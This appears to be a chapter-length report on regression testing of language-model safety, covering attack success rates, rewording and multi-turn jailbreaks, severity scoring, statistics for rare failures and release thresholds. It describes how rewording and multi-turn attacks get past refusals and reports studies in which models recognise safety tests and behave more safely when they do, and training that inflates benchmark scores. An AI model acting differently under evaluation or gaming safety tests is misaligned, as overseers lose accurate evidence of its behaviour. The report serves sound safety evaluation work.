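In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) sent 97 SORRY-Bench requests about self-harm, violence and discrimination to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Claude refused 94 and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers' program, LEST, then made small changes to the requests by swapping words for near-synonyms, adding or removing adjectives and adverbs, paraphrasing, changing the grammatical person, or replacing one social group with another. After automatic checks of grammar, meaning and similarity, 1,836 variants remained.

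Three classifiers voted on each answer and flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a variant. Three researchers read all 312 and confirmed only 19. In 159 cases, the rewriting had changed the harmful intent, so answering was no longer a failure. In another 94, the model had not complied, and the remaining 40 were unclear or disputed. In one confirmed case, Claude refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another, and did so again in four reruns.

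The 19 failures are about 0.6% of the roughly 3,400 answers where a failure was possible, so rewording rarely broke a refusal. But at least one rewording worked in 11 of the 167 pairings of a model with a request it had refused, or 6.6%. The second figure matters more for judging the risk from an attacker who wants one particular answer, because the attacker can try several wordings. Both figures may be too low, because people read only the cases that the classifiers had flagged.

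LEST also compares a model's behaviour with its developer's published statements. The researchers found 56 safety claims in the two models' system cards, of which 29 could be tested by sending prompts. The SORRY-Bench requests were relevant to 17 of those. Complying with a harmful request would contradict nine of the 17, and the researchers found counterexamples to six of those nine. A single counterexample refutes a claim that a model never does something, but it hardly affects a claim about an average, such as Anthropic's sentence about results on a bias benchmark, which the slur case counts against.

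If a regression suite includes several wordings of each request, testers can report the share of requests where the model failed on at least one wording, alongside the attack success rate (ASR).

### Longer conversations

A single-turn suite cannot show what happens when an attacker reacts to the model's replies. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks per model. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but the results show how far single-turn and multi-turn success rates can diverge.

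| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, but its single-turn rate fell only from 34.15% to 23.98%. A single-turn suite would have shown only a small part of that change.

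Cisco sells security products for AI systems, and the report links to its own leaderboard, so the company has a commercial interest in concluding that ordinary benchmarks miss serious risks. Some of the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn results may come from the requests themselves, because the two sets seem to cover different topics. Cisco also chose many prompts because they had worked before, and tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product.

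Part of the increase may also come from extra attempts. If GPT-5.4 had a 2.74% chance of failing on each prompt, ten independent prompts would produce at least one failure 24% of the time, which is close to its multi-turn rate. But extra attempts cannot explain the results for Amazon's three Nova models, because their rates were lower in conversation.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested this explanation on five published multi-turn methods and four models. When they limited retries and the total number of messages, the success rates of three methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points on every model, while those of the other two changed by less than eight. Requiring three judges to agree on each success lowered one method's rate on GPT-5 from 71.1% to 12.0%. With both the limits and the agreement rule, the five methods still succeeded on 7.6% to 25.2% of requests to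 GPT-5. Extra attempts and lenient judges thus explain much, but not all, of the reported success of multi-turn attacks.

Other evidence also points to a real but uneven multi-turn effect. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one single-turn and one multi-turn attempt at the same harmful goals, and the multi-turn attempts still succeeded more often. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that handle payments and found a large multi-turn effect in just one category of attack, where unauthorised transfers rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In the other five categories combined, they rose only from 9 in about 34,500 to 18 in about 32,700, so a single overall multi-turn rate would have hidden the difference between categories.

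An attacker can also have a low success rate per attempt and still be likely to succeed eventually. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated attacker that kept searching for ways to break a model. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. In biology and chemistry, it succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios.

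A team can use its single-turn suite for every build and run a smaller multi-turn test before major releases. It should report the two results separately because they estimate different quantities, as *EvalSafetyGap* also argues.

### How harmful the failures are

An ASR counts every harmful answer equally, whether it is a crude joke or detailed instructions for violence. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Microsoft's Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) measured the severity of both prompts and answers. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The researchers sent each prompt to either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, without filters, and people rated both the prompt and the answer as safe, low, medium or high.

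The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Most of the equally severe answers were safe answers to safe prompts. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 (89%) got a less severe answer, 83 an equally severe one and eight a more severe one.

Of the 141 harmful answers, 95 were low severity, 39 medium and seven high. An ordinary test would report them as a single rate of 11.3%. In the hypothetical example below, two versions have the same ASR on 1,000 prompts, but version B's failures are much more serious.

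| | Low | Medium | High | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 27 | 3 | 0 | 3% |
| Version B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3% |

If a new model had the same attack success rate (ASR) as the old one but its harmful answers were more severe, a test based only on the ASR would not detect the regression. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the number of answers at each severity level. An average severity is less informative, because nobody has shown that three low-severity answers do as much harm as one high-severity answer.

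Hu and colleagues also give a real example of two models that differ despite equal rates on harmful prompts. In a second test, with 600 public prompts, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each gave harmful answers to 17.2% of the harmful prompts, but GPT-4.1 did so on 6.3% of the safe prompts and DeepSeek on 14.0%. Across all prompts, the answer was more severe than the prompt 3.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 7.8% for DeepSeek. Most of the difference therefore came from safe prompts, which a suite of harmful requests would not contain.

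These figures are only a rough guide because a GPT-5 grader assigned the labels. When the researchers compared a similar grader with human labels on the first set of answers, only 23% of the answers it labelled harmful were actually harmful, and it found 48% of the harm that people found. Some answers labelled harmful in the public test were accurate accounts of history. The severity scale also measures how explicit a text is, not how much damage it could do. Even in the human-labelled set, an explanation of how a historical torture device worked counted as medium violence. A team that worries about weapons or fraud needs a scale that also covers whether the instructions would work, and needs people to apply it at least to the answers that its automated grader flags.

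### From thousands of prompts to millions of requests

By the rule of three, zero harmful answers to 3,000 independent prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.1%. At that upper limit, a service that receives 100 million similar requests would give 100,000 harmful answers. The true number could be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 100,000.

Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, calculates how often a model with a given true failure rate would complete a test with no failures.

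| True rate | 520 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 36.8% |

A suite as large as AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would almost always catch a model that fails 1% of the time, but would usually miss one that fails 0.1% of the time. Near-duplicate prompts make it less sensitive. No suite of a practical size is large enough to reliably detect the rarest failures.

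Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results altogether. To compare a worrying rate p₁ with an acceptable rate p₀, she divides the probability of a clean result under the first by its probability under the second:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose a team initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 prompts with no failure, Λ is 0.07, and the probability that the true rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%. The same clean result is therefore much weaker evidence when the failures in question are rare.

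For rare failures, a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones helps more than a longer list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, that is as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be that its failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The campaign percentages are illustrative, and a team would have to estimate them by running the campaign against models it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

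In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic estimate each prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the model's probability of writing a particular harmful text. They then use the ten highest estimates to predict the highest chance for any prompt in a much larger set.

Their method relies on a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the chance of harm for the worst prompt expected among n, then for large n

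$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are positive numbers estimated from the test. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The left side has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 would have a chance of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. A test with few or no harmful answers could therefore still warn of trouble at a larger scale.

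Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a remote risk from a likely one, but too rough to set a precise release limit. The experiments used models from 2024 and deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Because the forecast depends on only ten of the test prompts, an unusual sample can also make it inaccurate.

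### Why real requests differ from the suite

The forecasts also rely on the assumption that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real requests, and the figure of 100,000 failures relies on a similar one. Neither assumption holds for a suite of harmful requests, because most people never make such requests.

Kaur measured how similar the text of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts is to that of 9,089 real user messages. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another, but only about 0.06 to the real messages, which shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack messages that could be used to check this.

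The difference can make a suite result too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose one in 1,000 of a service's 100 million requests resembles the suite, and the model answers 0.1% of those harmfully. That makes 100 harmful answers, far fewer than the 100,000 expected if the 0.1% rate applied to every request. But if the other 99.9 million requests get harmful answers at a rate of one in 100,000, they add 999, about nine-tenths of the total. Improving the suite result would not prevent any of those 999.

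Hu and colleagues found that harmless messages sometimes get harmful answers. In their human-labelled set, 40 answers were more severe than the prompt, and 32 of those followed a prompt with no harmful content. Most were low in severity and none were high. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a more serious case.

To estimate safety in use, a team needs a random sample of real conversations, which it can collect during a limited release with suitable privacy protection. Such a sample will contain few serious attacks, so the team still needs the suite.

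### When a model recognises the test

Even a prompt copied from real use may get a different answer if the model detects that it is part of a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs on safety benchmarks. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Claude models raised the possibility that they were being tested more often in safety-related research scenarios than in general ones. A suite of blunt harmful requests is probably easy to recognise as a test.

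It is harder to establish whether recognising a test makes models behave more safely. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the internal signals linked to recognition. According to the FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing some of these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to more misaligned behaviour. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that a similar intervention significantly changed safety behaviour in several open models, though the effect varied by model.

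Feng and colleagues found a problem with this kind of evidence. They identified 5,000 neurons in each model that were associated with mentions of a test, and held them at their usual level for other text. The models then mentioned tests in at most 1.4% of runs, and one of them, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer requests. But it refused less even in runs where it would not have mentioned a test. The mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons also promote refusal directly. An intervention meant to remove test recognition can therefore also weaken refusals directly.

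Experiments that edit only the written reasoning avoid this problem, but their results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which mentions of a test had little causal effect on open models' behaviour, and another in which they raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on the FORTRESS safety benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently.

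The kind of test a model suspects may also matter. According to the abstract of *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often on FORTRESS when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its limits. Most of that gap probably doesn't come from the model's remark about the test. In the paper's closest comparison, keeping a remark about a safety test raised refusals by only about 4 points, and keeping one about an ability test made no significant difference. An obviously harmful request may prompt both the remark and the refusal.

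These studies suggest that test recognition can inflate safety scores, though usually by much less than the raw correlations imply. In a regression test, this inflation matters most if the new version recognises tests more often than the old one. Feng and colleagues saw such a change in the OLMo 3 model family, where the final stage of training substantially increased how often the model mentioned tests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If recognition rises from 20% to 60% of prompts, the ASR falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, although the model is no safer in real use.

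Testers who can read a model's reasoning should compare how often the two versions mention being tested. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers should also compare the versions on prompts that look like ordinary messages. If the new version does better only on the obvious test prompts, a plausible reason is that it recognises them as tests.

### Training for the test

A developer can also lower the ASR by training a model for the suite, either on leaked prompts or perhaps without using any of the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, even though they never mentioned a test. Keeping the prompts secret would not prevent this if the training data describe the suite's design.

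A model's score may also improve because the model has become more capable overall. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and others, which found that results on many safety benchmarks, including tests with fixed attacks, rise with a model's general ability. Resistance to attackers who adapt was less closely related to ability. A more capable model can therefore do better on a fixed test suite without improving as much against people who change their approach.

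Developers can reasonably reply that they are supposed to fix the failures a test finds. If a model used to explain how to commit a certain fraud and now refuses, users are better off, even if the developer trained on that exact request. But it is a mistake to treat improvement on known failures as an estimate of improvement elsewhere.

Kaur recommends reporting success rates for attack types the developer has not seen alongside those for known types, to measure how far the improvement extends. If training lowers the success rate from 5% to 1% on the known set but only from 5% to 4% on the unseen set, most of the gain is specific to the known set. Once developers have trained on a prompt, testers can move it to a separate list of fixed failures and write a new prompt to replace it in the main total.

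### What the suite does support

A regression suite is best at showing changes on known prompts. If a new version complies with requests that the old one refused, and people have confirmed that it did, developers know that something has got worse, even if such requests are rare in real traffic.

Because a single-turn suite takes few resources to run, it can also catch a regression before users encounter it. A team can check this by running the suite on a copy of the model with some of its safety training deliberately removed. If the ASR barely rises, a steady ASR after a real update is weak evidence that safety hasn't regressed. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such weakened models but almost never report how often their test prompts succeed against them.

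Confirmed failures set a lower limit on the number of weaknesses in a model. Moshood and colleagues found at least 11 combinations of a model and a request for which some wording got past a refusal, and this minimum holds however the prompts were sampled. There may be many more. The count does not set a lower limit on how often users receive harmful answers, because that also depends on how often people send such requests.

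## Setting a threshold for release

After comparing two versions, a team has to decide whether to release the new one. A release threshold is a rule, set in advance, for which results would stop the release. Without one, a team under pressure to ship can explain away almost any rise in the ASR.

Most thresholds follow one of four rules or combine several of them.

| Rule | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
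|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum | ASR below 5% | Anyone can check it | Ignores a regression that stays under the limit |
| Relative to other models | Better than the average of ten reference models | Allows for how hard the prompts are | Passes a bad model if the others are worse |
| No worse than the previous version | ASR rises by less than 0.5 points | Tests for regression directly | Accepts the old version's faults |
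| No failures in named categories | No harmful answer about child abuse | Keeps an average from hiding the worst harms | Gets easier to pass with fewer prompts |

### A fixed maximum: China's 90% mark

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to contain none of 31 listed risks. It applies to public generative AI services, mainly those that can shape public opinion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The risks range from inciting subversion and promoting terrorism to discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement, so the 90% threshold is not comparable with an attack success rate on dangerous requests alone. The threshold applies to the model's outputs before any further processing, so filtering them does not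 help a provider pass.

The standard lists retesting after a model update as one possible safety measure. It also requires providers to have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after important updates, and assessors check that the records exist. But the pass mark stays at 90% whatever the previous version scored, so a service that fell from 99% to 91% would usually pass.

Appendix B of the standard, which is for reference, describes how to run the test. Most of its numbers come from a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an English version titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024).

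| | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Main question bank | At least 2,000 questions | The same, covering every language and type of output |
| Questions per risk | At least 50 for 17 risks, 20 for the other 14 | The same |
| Samples | At least 1,000 each for human, keyword and classifier checks | At least 1,000 each for human and automatic checks |
| Acceptable outputs | At least 90% in each check | At least 90% in each check |
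| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% of 300 or more | The same |
| Questions it should answer | Refuses at most 5% of 300 or more | The same |

The 2025 version kept the 90% mark in the main text but moved the sampling details into the appendix. Both versions recommend updating the question banks at least once a month, but a provider that also wants to compare model versions has to keep part of the bank unchanged.

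Without the limit on refusing ordinary questions, a service that refused everything would pass, because a refusal normally counts as an acceptable output. A model can also meet the overall mark while failing every question about one risk. If 50 of 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and nothing else would score 97.5%.

### What a pass mark does to borderline services

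A service can also pass or fail by luck. If its true share of acceptable outputs is q and the 1,000 results are independent, its chance of passing one check is

$$\Pr(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=900}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{1000-k}$$

A stricter rule would require the lower confidence limit, not just the measured rate, to reach 90%. With a one-sided 95% limit, a service would need 916 acceptable outputs out of 1,000.

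| True share of acceptable outputs | Passes if the measured rate is at least 90% | Passes if the lower limit is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |
| 93% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

The ordinary rule passes about one in six services that are truly at 89% and rejects about one in eight at 91%. The stricter rule almost never passes a service at 89%, but it rejects most services at 91%. The better choice depends on whether the regulator considers it worse to admit a service that should fail or to reject one that should pass.

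Using the confidence limit also gives providers a reason to run larger tests, because the score they need falls from 93% on 300 questions to 91.6% on 1,000 and 90.5% on 10,000. Under the ordinary rule, a provider just below the mark is more likely to pass with a small sample, where luck affects the score more.

Chance matters less if the bank is small. With a bank of 2,000 questions and a model that always gives the same answers, the 17% in the table falls to about 9%, because the sample covers half the bank. Requiring two checks also makes a lucky pass less likely. If the samples are independent and the judges make no mistakes, a service at 89% passes both checks about 3% of the time, and a service at 91% does so about 77% of the time. With the three checks in the 2024 document, these figures would be 0.5% and 67%. Allowing retakes makes a lucky pass more likely. A service at 89% that could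 retake a single check with new samples would pass within five tries about 60% of the time.

### xAI's limit of one in 20

xAI, which develops the Grok models, set a fixed limit for a much narrower group of requests. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a system answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. The queries came from an internal set on biology and chemistry, which the company had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In December, xAI (2025) repeated the limit in a new framework and said that it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks.

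The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 no longer states the limit. It still makes acceptable risk a condition of release, but describes the final decision as a judgement based on all the available evidence. This judgement can consider facts that a single rate misses, such as a severe failure that human testers found, but outsiders can no longer check a result against a stated limit.

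Even a numerical limit is hard to check unless it specifies which requests it covers and how many to test. In a test of 100 requests, a model with a true answer rate of 7% would answer fewer than 5% about 16% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 7% of single-turn requests that violated company policy with reasoning and 5% without it. Neither result is clearly below the limit of one in 20, but that limit apparently covered a different set of requests.

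The card also reports that the filter for restricted biology queries missed 3% of them in plain form and 20% when they came with a prompt injection, which is text meant to override the system's instructions. The model may still refuse a query that the filter misses, so the share it answers may be lower. Because the two miss rates differ so much, anyone who sets a fixed limit should specify whether it applies to plain requests, attacks, or both.

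### Relative to other models

A fixed limit of 5% is easy to meet on AdvBench but hard on prompts that developers chose because models fail them. Relative rules account for this difference by comparing the model with other models on the same prompts.

MLCommons defines most AILuminate grades relative to a reference system. In the first version, released in 2024, a system was "good" if its rate of violating answers was 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's rate. A lower rate earned "very good", a higher rate of up to 3 times the reference was "fair", and anything above that was "poor". Only the top grade, "excellent", had a fixed limit, of 0.1%.

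These grades help buyers choose between products but are too coarse for regression testing. If the reference system's rate is 2%, "good" covers rates from 1% to 3%, so an update could raise a system's rate from 1.1% to 2.9% without changing its grade.

garak uses a finer scale. According to garak's *Calibration*, its developers run each test on a group of recent models and calculate the mean pass rate μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the models' results vary. For a target with pass rate p, where p is 1 minus the ASR, the score is

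$$Z=\frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A Z-score of zero is average, and garak describes anything above +1 as much better than average. Its documentation warns that a model can get a great Z-score and still perform badly, because the other models performed badly too. Suppose the reference models pass 60% of a test on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A target that passes 75% gets a Z-score of +1.5, although a quarter of the attacks succeed. On an easier test, where the average is 99% and the standard deviation 0.5 points, a target that passes 98% would score −2, although only 2% of attacks succeed. (garak sets a minimum value for σ, so the actual score may be less extreme.)

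The choice of reference models also affects the Z-score. garak's developers include at most two models from any provider and prefer those with downloadable weights, because these are easiest to test. A commercial product is therefore compared mostly with open models, which may be less safe. When the developers replace old reference models with better ones, an unchanged target gets a lower score. If the average in the first example rose from 60% to 80%, the same target's score would fall from +1.5 to −0.5. A team that compares versions by Z-score should therefore use the same reference results for both.

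### No worse than the previous version

A regression test works best with the rule that a new version must be no worse than the old one, within a small margin. Developers often publish the results needed for this comparison without saying what result would have stopped the release. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives the share of requests that each version complied with.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
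|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Child safety | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Dual-use hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |

Grok 4.6 did better on three tests and worse on two. The self-harm test also counts refusals that don't direct the user to help. If xAI had required every rate to stay the same or fall, it could not have released the model. The card gives no pass mark for any of these tests. It also omits the number of prompts, so readers cannot tell how much of each change is due to chance.

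Testing whether the rise on StrongREJECT is statistically significant requires knowing how many prompts newly failed and how many improved. If xAI used the standard 313 prompts, failures rose from about five to 12. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.016 if seven prompts newly failed and none improved, but 0.14 if 12 newly failed and five improved. A developer could resolve this uncertainty by publishing both counts.

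Anthropic and OpenAI also compare new models with their predecessors, and they reported the regressions in Claude Mythos Preview and gpt-5-main described earlier.

A comparison with the previous version can also lead to a correction. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. After such a change, testers have to rerun the harmless prompts as well.

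A rule that compares each release only with the previous one has two weaknesses. It accepts the previous version's flaws, so if that version answers 20% of harmful requests, its successor can too. It also allows slow drift. If each release passes while its true attack success rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, a rate of 2% becomes 4% after ten releases. A team can prevent this drift by adding a fixed maximum or by comparing every version with the same older version.

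### No failures in named categories

For some harms, a company may decide to stop a release over a single confirmed failure. Sexual content involving children is the usual example, and the rate of 0.00% for both Grok versions would satisfy such a rule. The rule's main advantage is that good results in other categories cannot make up for a failure in that one.

A rule that allows no failures is less strict than it sounds unless it also sets the number of prompts, because a company that tests less is more likely to pass. A model that fails on 0.1% of requests in a category has a 90% chance of passing with 100 prompts, 37% with 1,000, and 5% with 3,000.

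The judge's mistakes can also make a safe model fail. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, it will flag about five of 1,000 answers from a perfectly safe model, and the model will receive no flags less than 1% of the time. People therefore have to read every flagged answer before it stops a release. They should also read a sample of the unflagged answers, since a lenient judge would make the rule easy to satisfy.

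### What else a release decision needs

A threshold for one suite is only part of a release decision, because a single-turn ASR is weak evidence of how a model will behave in long conversations, under new attacks or in ordinary use. Several companies have published frameworks for the whole decision. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller ones, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

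OpenAI is working towards safety cases, a method that aviation and nuclear power already use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes them as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and as a goal the company has not yet reached. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers safeguards from training to deployment. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), OpenAI said that the safety-case process requires stronger evidence of a model's behaviour throughout training. OpenAI expects this to slow releases but increase confidence in them.

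In a safety case, a regression result can support a specific claim, for example that a new version's ASR on known requests has risen by less than 0.5 points. The claim that the product is safe enough to release needs further evidence, such as multi-turn attacks, tests of the filters and a plan for monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. Monitoring can reveal failures that the suite missed, but only after users have received the answers.

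A failed regression test can matter more to a release decision than a passed one. Confirmed new failures are a good reason to stop the release, whatever the other evidence shows, but a pass only removes one reason to stop it.

The framework also has to specify who decides. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

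### When the threshold becomes the target

A common objection to published thresholds is that developers will stop improving once they meet them. If the threshold is 90%, raising a service's score from 93% to 98% doesn't change whether it passes. Developers can also lower the attack success rate by training on the suite, choosing easier prompts or switching to a more lenient judge.

The Chinese standard is open to this objection because providers may build their own question banks. The minimum numbers ensure that a bank is large and varied, but not that it is difficult. Two services could both score 95%, one on blunt requests that almost every model refuses and the other on carefully disguised ones.

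Results for Grok 4.6 also suggest caution about a developer's own tests. According to xAI's model card, the model refused 100% of the dangerous requests in an internal biology set. xAI also reports that in an outside test by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, the model refused 59.2% of red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of routine ones. No other model in that test exceeded 50% on both measures. The tests differ in content and probably in difficulty, and LatchBio tested the model as an agent, so the gap does not show that xAI tuned the model to its own set. But a company that set its threshold using only the internal set would miss the failures that LatchBio found.

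A company can publish the release rule, the number of prompts and the results, but hide some prompts from the people who train the model, so that they know the standard but not the exact questions. An outside group can write the hidden prompts and choose the judge. This is better than keeping the threshold secret, because the developers who could tune the model would still know the threshold, and secrecy would make it easier to change the number after seeing a bad result.

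Publishing the number of failures in each category lets others apply a stricter limit. It also gives a developer some reason to improve beyond the pass mark, since customers can tell a model that barely passed from one that did much better.

### A worked rule for one release

Suppose a team has a fixed suite of 4,000 unrelated harmful prompts, 400 in each of ten categories, and 1,000 harmless prompts as a control. It sends each prompt once to the old and new versions of the deployed system, on the same days and under the same settings. People read every answer that the judge flags, so the counts below include only confirmed failures.

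Before the run, the team chooses a non-inferiority margin of 0.5 percentage points for the overall ASR, based mainly on how much added harm to allow. If the service receives 10,000 requests a day like those in the suite, an increase of 0.5 points means 50 more harmful answers a day, which is the most the team will accept.

The margin also has to be larger than the noise. When the team ran the old version twice, 40 of the 4,000 verdicts changed, half in each direction. The net increase was zero, but its upper limit was still 0.26 points, so an unchanged model would usually fail with a margin of 0.2 points.

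Each category has only 400 prompts, so its margin has to be wider. If about five verdicts per category change by chance, roughly one unchanged category in 20 would fail with a margin of 2 points, and more than a third of unchanged versions would fail in at least one of the ten categories. With a margin of 3 points, only about 1% of unchanged versions would fail in at least one category, but the test can miss a real rise of one or two points in a single category.

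To limit drift, the team adds a fixed maximum of 3% for the overall ASR. It allows no failures in the child sexual abuse and weapons of mass destruction categories. The over-refusal rate must be below 5%. All limits except the zero-failure limit apply to the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Check | Limit | Result | Upper limit | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in overall ASR | 0.5 points | 0.15 points (80 failures to 86) | 0.44 points | Yes |
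| Overall ASR | 3% | 2.15% | 2.6% | Yes |
| Rise in fraud category | 3 points | 2.0 points (nine newly failing, one newly fixed) | 3.3 points | No |
| Rise in each other category | 3 points | No large change | Below 3 points | Yes |
| Two named categories | No confirmed failure | Three flagged, none confirmed | Not used | Yes |
| Over-refusal | 5% | 3.4% | 4.5% | Yes |

The overall ASR hardly changed because 28 prompts newly failed and 22 were fixed. But nine of the new failures concern fraud, so the new version fails the category check and the team holds the release.

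Two people then read all 28 new failures without knowing which version wrote them. They rate each answer's severity and look for a common cause. In this example, eight of the nine fraud requests claim to be for staff training, and the answers would help a real fraudster. The readers can also stop a release that has passed every numerical check if they find a new failure too serious for the team to accept even once.

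After the developers fix the problem, the team reruns the whole suite and adds 400 fraud prompts that the developers have not seen. The nine old prompts alone would show only that the model now refuses those requests. The team also limits the number of retests, because each one gives an unacceptable version another chance to pass. A version whose true rise equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

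Sometimes a team has a good reason to release a version that failed the test. Suppose the new version fixes a security flaw that lets attackers read users' conversations. Delaying the release would leave users exposed, but going ahead would make some kinds of fraud easier.

The procedure for exceptions requires the product team to explain in writing why it cannot wait. The safety team adds the failed result, the answers that led to it and its own recommendation. A senior manager outside the product team makes the decision and signs it. No one may grant an exception for the two categories that allow no failures.

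In this case, the manager allows the release for 14 days, provided the team first adds a stricter fraud filter and tests it on the fraud prompts and the harmless set. The company publishes the exception with the test results. If the developers have not fixed the model by then, the team has to withdraw it or apply again. The next version is still compared with the old one, so the higher fraud rate does not become the new baseline.
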